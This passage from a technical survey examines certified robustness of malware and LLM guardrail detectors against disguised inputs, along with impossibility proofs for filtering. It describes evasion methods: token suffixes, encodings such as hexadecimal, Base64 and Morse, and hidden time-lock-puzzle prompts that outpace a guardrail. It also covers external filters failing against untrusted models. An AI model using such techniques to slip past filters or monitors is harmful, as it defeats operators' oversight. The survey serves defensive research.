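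The bound applies only to the population sampled, the transformations in *T*, and the detector tested. If the sample came from a public collection of blunt requests, the bound doesn't cover subtler ones. The detection rate under a cipher missing from *T* could be zero. Changing the detector's threshold or training it further requires a new test. The developers also have to stop adjusting the detector before the tester draws the sample. If they keep changing it until it catches all 299 items, the perfect score no longer supports the bound.

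Attackers break the sampling assumption because they choose their items. At a worst-case rate of 99%, one item in a hundred gets through in at least one form. A sender who can try items on a copy of the detector will find such an item after about 100 attempts on average, or 1,000 if the rate is 99.9%. Software that writes and submits messages automatically can easily make that many attempts. The bound is useful for estimating how much ordinary harmful traffic a detector will catch, but it guarantees little against a determined attacker.

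*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a statistical certificate to the output of language models. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model writes it and flags any that exceeds a risk threshold. The framework then calculates an upper bound on the remaining risk using conformal prediction, which turns results on a sample into a guarantee about new cases. Conformal methods normally assume that the new cases come from the same source as the sample, so a sender who chooses prompts to defeat the guardrail breaks this assumption too.

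### Erasing what the sender may have added

A certificate for a single input doesn't depend on how the sender chooses a disguise, because it covers every version within its limit. The simplest example deals with senders who add text to a harmful prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses an ordinary safety classifier as a filter and sets a limit *d* on the number of added tokens. If the sender can add tokens only at the end, the procedure works as follows:

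1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and continue up to *d* tokens.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt *P*, and a sender adds at most *d* tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions must then be exactly *P*. The filter flags that version, so the procedure flags the longer prompt, whichever tokens the sender added.

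A tester can therefore calculate the certified detection rate from the filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts alone. Kumar and colleagues found that Meta's general model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and that their fine-tuned version of the small language model DistilBERT flagged all 120 prompts held out from its training. These rates hold for any addition of up to *d* tokens, but only for prompts like those in the test. If the 120 prompts are a random sample, the statistical lower bound on DistilBERT's detection rate in the population is 97.5%.

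The same idea works for text that the sender inserts elsewhere in the prompt, but the procedure has to check more versions. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, it has to try every set of up to *d* tokens. The table shows the effect with the DistilBERT filter. The version counts are for a 14-token prompt, which is about the average length of the harmless prompts in the test.

| Tokens erased, at most | Versions to check | Average time per prompt | Harmless prompts passed |
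|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 100% |
| 2 | 106 | 0.32 seconds | 100% |
| 4 | 1,471 | 4.59 seconds | 100% |
| 6 | 6,476 | 28.11 seconds | 99.2% |

A 100-token prompt would have about 1.3 billion versions in the last row, so the certificate for scattered tokens is practical only for short prompts with very few added tokens.

Each extra version of a prompt that the classifier checks is another chance for a false alarm, as with multiple candidate decodings. For example, erasing "not" from "do not open the door" reverses the instruction, and the result may look harmful even though the original was not. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 3% with Llama 2. Those rates are high for a service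 with mostly harmless users.

Flagging a prompt when any single version is flagged gives a much stronger certificate than a majority vote would. Under a majority vote, a harmful prompt could get through because most of its shortened versions could still contain some of the added text and pass the filter. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same versions can't certify more than *d*/2 added tokens, so erasing up to 20 tokens would protect against at most 10.

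They also tested checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected over 90% of harmful prompts with automatically generated endings of up to 20 tokens and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. It may be a sensible compromise for an operator, but the detection rate is no longer certified, because the random selection can omit the one version that equals *P*.

Erase-and-check depends on the original prompt surviving intact inside the longer one. If the sender misspells one of the original words, erasing cannot restore it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the prompt itself for future work.

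### Voting over copies with most of their bytes deleted

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*RS-Del*, 2023) certify malware detectors against changes to the original file as well as additions. They measure a change by its edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another. For example, "lunch" and "launch" are one edit apart.

A certificate with a radius of 128 proves that the verdict is the same for every file within 128 edits of the original. Testing them all is impossible, because there are more than 10³⁰⁸ such files. Huang and colleagues instead use randomised deletion:

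1. Make a thousand or more copies of the file, deleting each byte at random with a high probability *q*, such as 99.5%.
2. Run a classifier that has trained on such damaged files on each copy.
3. Flag the original file if the share of flagged copies reaches a threshold, normally one half.

The proof is easiest to follow for replaced bytes. Suppose the sender replaces *r* bytes, and we make the same random deletions in the original and altered files. With probability *q*ʳ, the deletions remove all *r* positions that differ, so the two damaged copies are identical.

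Let *μ* be the share of the original's copies that the classifier flags. At most 1 − *μ* of the deletion patterns can produce both identical copies and a verdict of harmless. Even if the classifier passes every copy in which an altered byte survives, the share of the altered file's copies that it flags is therefore at least

*q*ʳ − (1 − *μ*)

With *q* = 0.995 and *r* = 128, *q*ʳ is about 0.526. If the classifier flags every copy of the original, it must still flag at least 52.6% of the copies after 128 replacements, so the majority can't change. The largest radius certifiable this way is 138 if the classifier flags all the copies and 119 if it flags 95% of them. The proof is longer for insertions and deletions because they shift the remaining bytes, but Huang and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any mixture of up to *r* edits.

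Nobody can run the classifier on every possible damaged copy, so the method estimates *μ* from a sample. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester sets in advance. An attacker can't undermine this sampling by choosing a particular file, because the detector chooses the deletions at random.

A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius but leaves the classifier with less to work with. On a collection of about 13,900 test files, the researchers found this trade-off:

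| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unchanged files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 98.9% | No certificate |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

Accuracy suffered more on a second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

*RS-Del* reports a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. This means that for 91% of all test files, harmful and harmless, the verdict was correct and provably unchanged within 128 edits. A detection rate, by contrast, counts only harmful files. The test files were almost evenly split between the two kinds, so the certified detection rate could be anywhere from about 82%, if all the failures were harmful files, to 100%, if all were harmless.

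Certifying verdicts on harmless files is less useful, since few senders want a harmless program to trigger an alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried thresholds that favour harmful verdicts, which raised the median radius for harmful files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, to reach a radius that large at a 99.5% deletion rate, the detector must flag a file when only about 5% of its copies look harmful. Erase-and-check takes this approach to its extreme and flags a prompt if even one version looks suspicious.

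A radius of 128 bytes is small compared with a whole program, but changes of that size can be enough to evade malware signatures. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of signatures on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. A sender could therefore break most of those matches with changes that the certificate covers. Certification is slow, however. At a 95% deletion rate, certifying the first collection took 65 hours with unoptimised software, or about 17 seconds per file, while the ordinary classifier processed the collection in 5 minutes.

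Researchers have since applied similar voting methods to language and, again, to malware. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classifiers and measures the radius in changed words or tokens. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies random changes to groups of a program's features.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) states a certificate for a vote over random selections of *k* units from a text of *N* units, of which the sender changes *r*. Let *A* be the winning verdict's share of the vote, *B* the runner-up's share, and *ρ* the probability that a selection contains no changed unit. The paper's condition for a certificate is

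*A* − *B* > 1 − 2*ρ*

This condition appears to be too weak. Suppose a text has ten words, each selection contains one word, and the classifier judges all ten selections from the original harmful. If the sender changes nine words, *ρ* is 0.1 and the condition holds, since 1 is greater than 0.8. But nine of the ten selections now contain a changed word, and the classifier could judge all nine harmless. Under the argument used for randomised deletion, the margin would have to exceed 2 − 2*ρ*, which is 1.8 here and impossible to reach. Certificates need as much checking as other proofs, because an error can make an unprotected input appear guaranteed.

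### Alarms that extra features can't cancel

A sender can often add material to a program or message more easily than remove it. In Lowd and Meek's study, added words lowered the spam's score enough to get it past the filters. A classifier in which added material can never lower the score doesn't have this weakness.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a malware detector on this principle. They represent a program by a list of features with the value 0 or 1, such as whether it imports a particular library function. The classifier *f* gives 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It is monotonic if

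*x*ᵢ ≤ *x*′ᵢ for every feature *i* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

If the classifier flags *x* and the sender can only change features from 0 to 1, then it must also flag the changed input *x*′. The certificate has no radius, so it holds however many features the sender adds. It also holds if the sender knows exactly how the classifier works.

The difficult part is finding features that a sender can easily change in only one direction. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories from an earlier detector and kept eight. For example, adding an unnecessary import to a program is easy, but removing one that the program uses may require rewriting part of it. Digital signatures are the opposite, since anyone can remove one but few malware authors can obtain one from a trusted company. The researchers dropped network addresses and file-header data because senders can easily change them either way.

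The certificate depends on these judgements. If an attacker finds an easy way to access a library function without importing it, the proof about *f* remains correct but no longer applies to that attacker. Incer and colleagues anticipated one such problem. A program can import a function before or while it runs, and switching between the two is easy, so they merged both kinds of import into one feature.

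The researchers trained and tested the classifier on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, a detection rate about 13% lower than that of a classifier without these restrictions. The rate is lower partly because a monotonic classifier can't treat harmless features as evidence that a program is safe.

Microsoft nevertheless uses monotonic models in its Defender antivirus software, and notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of a running program, where each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A program therefore can't lower this estimate by following suspicious actions with a long series of ordinary ones.

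Both the features and the classifier have to be monotonic. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that histograms, which describe how often each value occurs, usually aren't. If 10 of a program's 100 instructions are suspicious, adding 900 ordinary ones lowers the suspicious share from 10% to 1%, but adding instructions can't lower the number of suspicious ones.

The same paper proves a converse, that every robust classifier can be written as a monotonic one if the features are suitably processed. The robust classifier's own verdict can serve as the feature, because none of the permitted changes can reverse a verdict of "harmful". This result doesn't by itself provide an accurate monotonic classifier.

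In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) try to make MalSets, a detector for Android apps, secure without losing performance. Earlier monotonic detectors used a fixed list of features from their training data, so new feature names added no evidence. In the MalSets data, 85% of the distinct feature names in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a text encoder to turn any feature name, including one absent from training, into a list of numbers.

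The detector then takes the largest value in each position across all of an app's features. If two features have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the result is (0.9, 0.3). Adding a feature with the values (0, 0.8) changes this to (0.9, 0.8). Adding a feature can raise a number but never lower one, and the last stage of the classifier is monotonic, so the final score can't fall. Ordinary detectors sum the values, so negative numbers from harmless features can cancel positive ones.

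Herzog and colleagues tried five families of attack, and none got malware past MalSets by adding features. MalSets also had the highest F1 score of all the detectors under attack, and the researchers report that it performs as well as the best available detectors on unaltered apps. That is good evidence that a monotonic detector need not be much less accurate than others. But the certificate applies only if the altered app keeps every original feature. They exclude removal and obfuscation, and the guarantee doesn't cover renaming a component either, because that removes one name and adds another.

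### An encoding is far outside the radius

These certificates rarely cover the transformations that are easiest for a sender to apply. For example, hexadecimal encoding turns a 1,000-byte text into a 2,000-byte one. Since a single edit changes the length by at most one byte, the encoded text is at least 1,000 edits from the original, far outside a certified radius of 128 edits. Yet a free program can encode the text almost instantly and recover the original exactly.

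Increasing the radius doesn't solve the problem for a text this short. Under the formula for randomised deletion with a majority vote, certifying 1,000 edits would require *q*¹⁰⁰⁰ to be at least one half, even if the classifier flagged every copy. The detector would have to delete at least 99.93% of the bytes, leaving fewer than one on average, which is too little for any classifier to judge the message. The method suits large programs better, since deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file still leaves about 1,250 bytes.

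Edit distance measures how much of a file has changed, which is a poor guide to both the sender's effort and the reader's understanding. Even changing 1,000 lower-case letters to capitals takes 1,000 edits, because every character is replaced. Inserting "not" and a space takes only four edits but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Huang and colleagues give a similar example, in which "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" each differ from "He likes cat" by one word. If a classifier is supposed to distinguish liking from hating, a certificate that fixes its verdict for every one-word change must be wrong about at least one of these sentences.

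The other certificates fail on hexadecimal for different reasons. The toy classifier for cooking recipes is monotonic, meaning that adding words to a text cannot lower its score, but encoding a recipe in hexadecimal still reduces the score to zero.

| Method | Does the certificate cover a 1,000-byte text in hexadecimal? |
|---|---|
| Random sample tested under every transformation in *T* | Only if *T* includes hexadecimal, and only as a statistical bound |
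| Erase-and-check | No, because the encoding replaces the original tokens |
| Randomised deletion with a radius of 128 | No, because the encoded text is at least 1,000 edits away |
| Monotonic classifier | No, because the original features disappear |
| Exact hexadecimal decoder before the detector | Yes |

Some researchers have tried to define the permitted changes by meaning instead of by edits. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) represents kinds of harmful behaviour as boxes in a numerical space and checks whether a guardrail classifier's score exceeds the threshold everywhere in each box. The classifier's final step always gives a higher score for a higher input, so the check can be exact without testing every point.

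For example, suppose the input to that final step is 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 3. The lowest possible value is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. If the threshold corresponds to −2, the classifier flags every point in the box. If it corresponds to 0, the classifier would pass at least one point in the box.

The paper applied this method to three guardrail classifiers for toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three had at least one unflagged point in every set of boxes tested, so none received a certificate. However, an unflagged point doesn't necessarily correspond to a sentence that anyone could write. Even a successful proof would cover a disguised message only if the message's numbers fell within the box, and they may fall outside it if the classifier can't read the encoding.

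### Exact decoding as a certificate

An exact normaliser satisfies *n*(*t*(*x*)) = *n*(*x*) for every transformation *t* in *T*, so the detector receives the same text for every version of an item, whatever the edit distance between versions. For some encodings, engineers can prove this equation from the decoder's rules without knowing anything about the classifier.

A normaliser can check whether an entire input is valid hexadecimal, decode it if so, and repeat this until the result is no longer valid. When it receives the encoded copy of *x*, the first decoding returns *x*, and the remaining steps are the same as if *x* had been submitted directly, so the final result is the same. This holds for any number of layers of encoding, and the process always ends because each decoding halves the length.

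The normaliser has to decode repeatedly because some ordinary words are also valid hexadecimal. Hexadecimal uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so "facade" is one such word. A normaliser that decoded only once would turn the plain word into three meaningless bytes and its encoded copy into "facade". The detector would then receive two different inputs, and the certificate would fail for that word. With repeated decoding, both versions become the same three bytes, so they get the same verdict. That verdict may well be wrong, because the detector no longer receives the word.

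An exact normaliser also makes the statistical test easier. Once engineers have proved the equation, a tester doesn't need any encoded items. If the tester draws 299 plain harmful items at random and the detector flags all of them after normalisation, then, with 95% confidence, the worst-case detection rate is at least 99% across the plain form and every number of hexadecimal layers. Testing alone could never cover an unlimited set of transformations. The bound still applies only to the population sampled and the detector tested.

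A normaliser can also be combined with a certified radius. Suppose a sender changes up to 128 bytes of a text and then encodes the result. If the decoder restores the edited text exactly, and that text isn't itself valid hexadecimal, a detector with a radius of 128 must give it the same verdict as the original. Changes made after encoding are harder to handle, because a single stray character can make the whole text invalid as hexadecimal, and a strict decoder will then leave it encoded. Separate certificates for edits and encoding don't cover every mixture of the two, so engineers have to prove the equation for the combinations they want to include.

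The proof is harder still for real messages, because an encoded passage may appear in the middle of ordinary text and the normaliser has to identify where it begins and ends. A decoder that guesses, such as the one for letter-shift ciphers in *DecipherGuard*, satisfies the equation only when it guesses correctly. For programs, Huang and colleagues note that undoing some disguises requires resolving conditions in the code, an NP-hard problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case.

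## Is there a limit that no classifier can pass?

If a decoder exactly reverses an encoding, it can guarantee that a classifier gives the encoded input the same verdict as the original. This guarantee covers every encoding the decoder was built to undo, and several proofs limit how much further it can extend. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some rule out much less than their summaries suggest.

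### A virus that consults the detector

The oldest of these proofs is about antivirus software. Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Suppose a detector *D* always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Someone can then write a program *P* that contains a copy of *D*, runs it on *P* itself, and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts:

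- if *D* flags *P*, then *P* stops without doing anything
- if *D* passes *P*, then *P* spreads

*D* is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be perfect. The makers of *D* can add a signature for *P*, but another program containing the updated detector will defeat the update. Cohen's proof therefore shows that every detector misclassifies some program, but leaves open whether a single virus could escape every detector.

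In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White proved that there can be a virus that no program detects perfectly, even if the program's author has analysed the virus thoroughly. Perfect detection here means only flagging every copy of this one virus and never flagging a program that isn't a virus. Each copy of the virus runs a test routine on itself. If the test flags the copy, the copy stops. Otherwise, it spreads and gives its offspring a new test routine chosen at random. For any detector, one possible copy has that detector as its test. If the detector flags this copy, the copy never spreads, so it isn't a virus and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector doesn't flag it, the copy spreads and the detector has missed a virus.

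This threat is weaker than it sounds. For a scanner whose program is a million bits long, the chance that a random program of the same length matches it is 1 in 2^1,000,000. An attacker could build the troublesome copy deliberately, but the scanner's makers could then add a signature for it. They could also flag every program that contains the virus's spreading code. That would cause false alarms only on programs that carry the code but never run it, and few users would mind losing those.

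Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* that, for a fixed collection of programs, a detector can keep its original detection and false alarm rates when the programs are disguised. The detector runs every program in the collection on a range of inputs and records the outputs. A disguised copy that behaves identically produces the same outputs, so the detector can recognise it. This requires that a manageable number of inputs be enough to distinguish the harmful programs from the harmless ones. The method fails if the disguised program decrypts itself only on the intended victim's machine, because the detector's runs then never trigger the harmful behaviour.

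### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They used Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every calculation, whether it ends, so no algorithm can identify every program that deletes files. Language models can read and write programs, so the same problem applies to a filter that judges their text by what that text would do when run.

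Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce every finite text and a filter that examines each output. They show that a filter with no misses and no false alarms exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would delete files. When no algorithm can do it, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

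If outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden texts is finite, so a lookup table could in principle filter them perfectly. For 100-character texts made up of only 26 letters and spaces, the table would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. A much shorter program might classify texts identically, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist of dangerous programs can be complete, because infinitely many programs behave the same way. An antivirus scanner that stores exact fingerprints of known files has this problem.

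### Any text could be a code for another

Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate result that does apply to texts of limited length. They require that a filter that forbids a text also forbid every encoded version the recipient can decode. They assume that the language model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Any permitted text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to forbid every text or none.

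If a cipher shifts each letter by a separate amount, "lunch" can decode to any of the 26⁵ = 11,881,376 five-letter sequences, depending on the key. A filter that receives only the word "lunch" can't determine which one the recipient will read.

However, the theorem allows any code, including a table that pairs a weather report with a forbidden recipe. Anyone who has that table already has the recipe, so they learn nothing new from receiving the weather report. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a transformation that works without knowing the output in advance. Encryption with a short key meets this requirement, but ordinary encrypted text looks like gibberish, which a filter can at least detect.

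The user usually also has to tell the model which code to apply. The theorem covers filters that examine only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly apply to filters that also examine the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier examines both. Such a filter's task could still be undecidable if the request contains an arbitrary program for encoding the reply.

### Puzzles that the filter has no time to solve

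Operators usually want a guardrail model to be much cheaper to run than the language model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how a sender could exploit that difference. They assume that the guardrail runs significantly faster than the language model, that it can't examine the language model's internals during use, and that time-lock puzzles exist.

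A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the version used here, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

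With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the squarings. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and they can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find their prime factors in a reasonable time.

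In Ball and colleagues' construction, the sender encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. The sender generates this prompt with a language model, which normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, and replaces those numbers with the hidden data. Because the data looks random, the prompt looks like any other from that language model. The model that receives the prompt recovers the data, solves the puzzle and follows the request, but a faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

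The detection rate on these prompts is practically equal to the false alarm rate, as it is for encoded text that a detector can't read. This is a much stronger conclusion than that one input evades detection, because the sender can produce such prompts easily and in large numbers.

But the theorem proves only that some language model is vulnerable in this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct, which looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary model would treat the prompt as ordinary text, and a sender who explained the scheme to the model would give the filter something to detect. The researchers reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their result is therefore a good reason not to rely on an external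 filter to control a model from an untrusted developer, but a much weaker reason to expect an ordinary model to respond to such prompts.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions. If the model and the sender share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts, as a normaliser does, but it assumes that the sender can embed a signal that survives any rewriting the filter is allowed to do.

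The researchers show that a model's harmful replies can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a reply filter that runs longer than the model. The proof defines harm by a puzzle hidden in the reply, which neither the model nor the filter can check. The researchers note that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and they give a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers as an example of the difficult case. The theorem therefore has little bearing on replies that openly give dangerous instructions.

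### Does Gödel's theorem apply to guardrails?

The proof that attracted the most attention in 2026 makes the broadest claim. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced that he had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Help Net Security repeated the claim in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

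Vassilev (2025) gives the argument in a preprint with the same title. It uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which is about statements of this form:

"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."

There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one text, so the statement is true for all but a finite number of texts *x*. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement for some large *n*. A short program could search through all texts and proofs, stop at the first proof the checker accepts, and output the text *x* that the proof is about. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only has to store the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits if *n* is a million. The program would then be much shorter than *n* bits and still output *x*, which contradicts the statement. So beyond a certain *n*, the checker can't verify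 any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so for some blocked prompt *x*, the checker can't verify a true statement about the length of the programs that output *x*. He concludes that for any policy, some prompts will evade it.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the argument in the preprint. The unverifiable statement is about program length, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block a prompt. Also, the *x* in the argument is one of the prompts that the policy already blocks. Suppose a cooking service forbids every prompt that contains the word "oven". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple word search catches all of them.

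Vassilev also gives a version for systems that accept prompts of limited length. In one case of that proof, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. He treats this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't verify the false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

Amer and colleagues prove, under their own assumptions, that some policies can't be enforced perfectly. Their conclusion is narrower than NIST's because it doesn't rule out enforcing other policies exactly. Vassilev criticises earlier work, including that of Glukhov and colleagues, for strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. His own argument assumes only that AI systems compute. But Glukhov and colleagues' assumption about what a model can encode connects their theorem to filtering, and Vassilev's proof doesn't make a similar connection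 between program length and evasion.

His practical advice is sensible with or without the proof. He recommends that operators keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have.

### An evading input can be cheap or practically unreachable

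A proof that an evading input exists usually doesn't show how hard it is to find. A proof of existence alone applies equally to a detector that lets through 1 in 10 random variants of a message and to one that lets through 1 in a trillion. A sender who can try 1,000 variants per second would need about a hundredth of a second on average to evade the first detector and about 32 years to evade the second.

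These theorems are also compatible with very low error rates in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed source of texts, some finite list covers, for example, more than 99.9% of the source's output. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the output. If no algorithm can decide the policy, no single procedure can build such a filter from every possible list. But the filter still exists, so undecidability alone doesn't imply a minimum average error rate.

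An attacker doesn't choose texts at the average rate, so Amer and colleagues give a separate formula for that case:

expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the probability that a user is an attacker, *σ* is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and *λ* is the smallest loss from such an output. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however rarely the filter fails for everyone else. None of the impossibility proofs gives a value of *σ* for a real system. Testers have to estimate it by attacking the system, and the result will depend on their skill and how much time they have.

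The proofs also do not contradict a bound over a listed set of transformations, or a proof that a decoder exactly undoes an encoding, because the input that evades the classifier may take a form that neither covers.

### Removing an assumption

Operators can respond to an impossibility proof by making one of its assumptions false. The simplest way is to flag everything the filter can't read. This works against ordinary encrypted text, but it also flags harmless encoded data and packed programs. Asghar and colleagues therefore consider a disguise successful if a detector can maintain its detection rate only by raising more false alarms. Flagging unreadable input does nothing against Ball and colleagues' hidden requests, because they are readable and look innocent.

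Accepting more false alarms also helps in only some cases. It works well against Chess and White's virus, where the extra false alarms are for programs that contain inactive virus code. It doesn't help against the hidden requests, because a filter would have to flag about half of the innocent prompts to catch half of the harmful ones. Even where detection improves, blocking permitted text can do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that the blocked text may include a warning about a danger or the information needed to fix a bad policy.

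A filter with as much computing power as the model would have time to solve the puzzles. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to ensure the filter was safe. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a filter only has to return a verdict and so has fewer opportunities to do harm than a model that writes long answers or uses tools. The greater difficulty is the cost of running the filter on every message.

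A probe on the language model's internal activations avoids much of that computation and isn't the kind of external filter the theorem covers. If the model decrypts a harmful request, the probe may then detect it. But a model designed to hide the request might also hide it from the probe.

Operators can instead limit what the model will decode. They can take away its ability to run programs, cap the computation it does before answering, or train it to refuse encoded instructions. A model that can't complete the *t* squarings can't open the puzzle. These limits also prevent some legitimate work with encoded files, and they don't stop a person who receives an encoded reply from decoding it with other software.

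The strictest limit that Glukhov and colleagues consider allows only requests and replies that the operator has approved in advance. Restricting the replies alone isn't enough, because even if only two are allowed, users who can still give the model arbitrary instructions can have each reply convey one bit of a forbidden text. A text of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 replies, so a limit on the number of requests could make this very slow.

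An operator of an AI agent can check its actions as well as its text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it observes every action before it happens and can stop it. Code that deletes a file can be disguised in many ways, but it eventually has to request the deletion. Such a monitor doesn't help when an ordinary action, such as sending an email, carries harmful content. To decide whether to allow the email, the monitor has to judge its text, where it has the same limits as any other filter.

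## What do current rules for testing AI safeguards ask about transformed inputs?

Developers have to measure how often attackers get past a real safeguard, because they can't derive that rate from theory. Public bodies have published advice on how to measure it, most of it voluntary. They generally ask for adversarial testing without specifying which transformations a test must include.

The main legal duty comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, using protocols that reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't name any transformations, so a developer could describe its work as adversarial testing whether it tried five kinds of typing error or 50 ciphers. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show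 that they comply. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks.

### NIST's list of disguises

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, treat transformed inputs in more detail. They explain encoded jailbreaks by "mismatched generalization". A language model learns to read many kinds of text, but its safety training covers fewer of them, so some inputs are readable to the model and unlike anything it learned to refuse. The taxonomy divides these inputs into four families:

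| Family | Examples in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Special encoding | Base64 |
| Character transformation | Letter-shift cipher, symbol replacement, Morse code |
| Word transformation | Synonyms, Pig Latin, splitting sensitive words into pieces |
| Prompt-level transformation | Translation into a less common language |

This classifies attacks but does not set out a test protocol. A tester who uses it to build the set *T* still has to choose specific ciphers, decide how many layers to allow and report the results separately. One figure per family would not be enough. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B caught most harmful prompts written with look-alike symbols but none in Morse code, although both belong to the character family.

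Vassilev and colleagues give clearer advice on adaptive testers. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because it also has to work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They admit that this testing is difficult and slow, and that many new defences look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They also warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. An evaluation measures a system at one moment, so they suggest continuing to test after release.

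They add that detectors can have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor, as Llama Guard 3 did on indirectly worded requests. To estimate how much harm gets through, a tester therefore needs both the detector's result and the model's result on each item.

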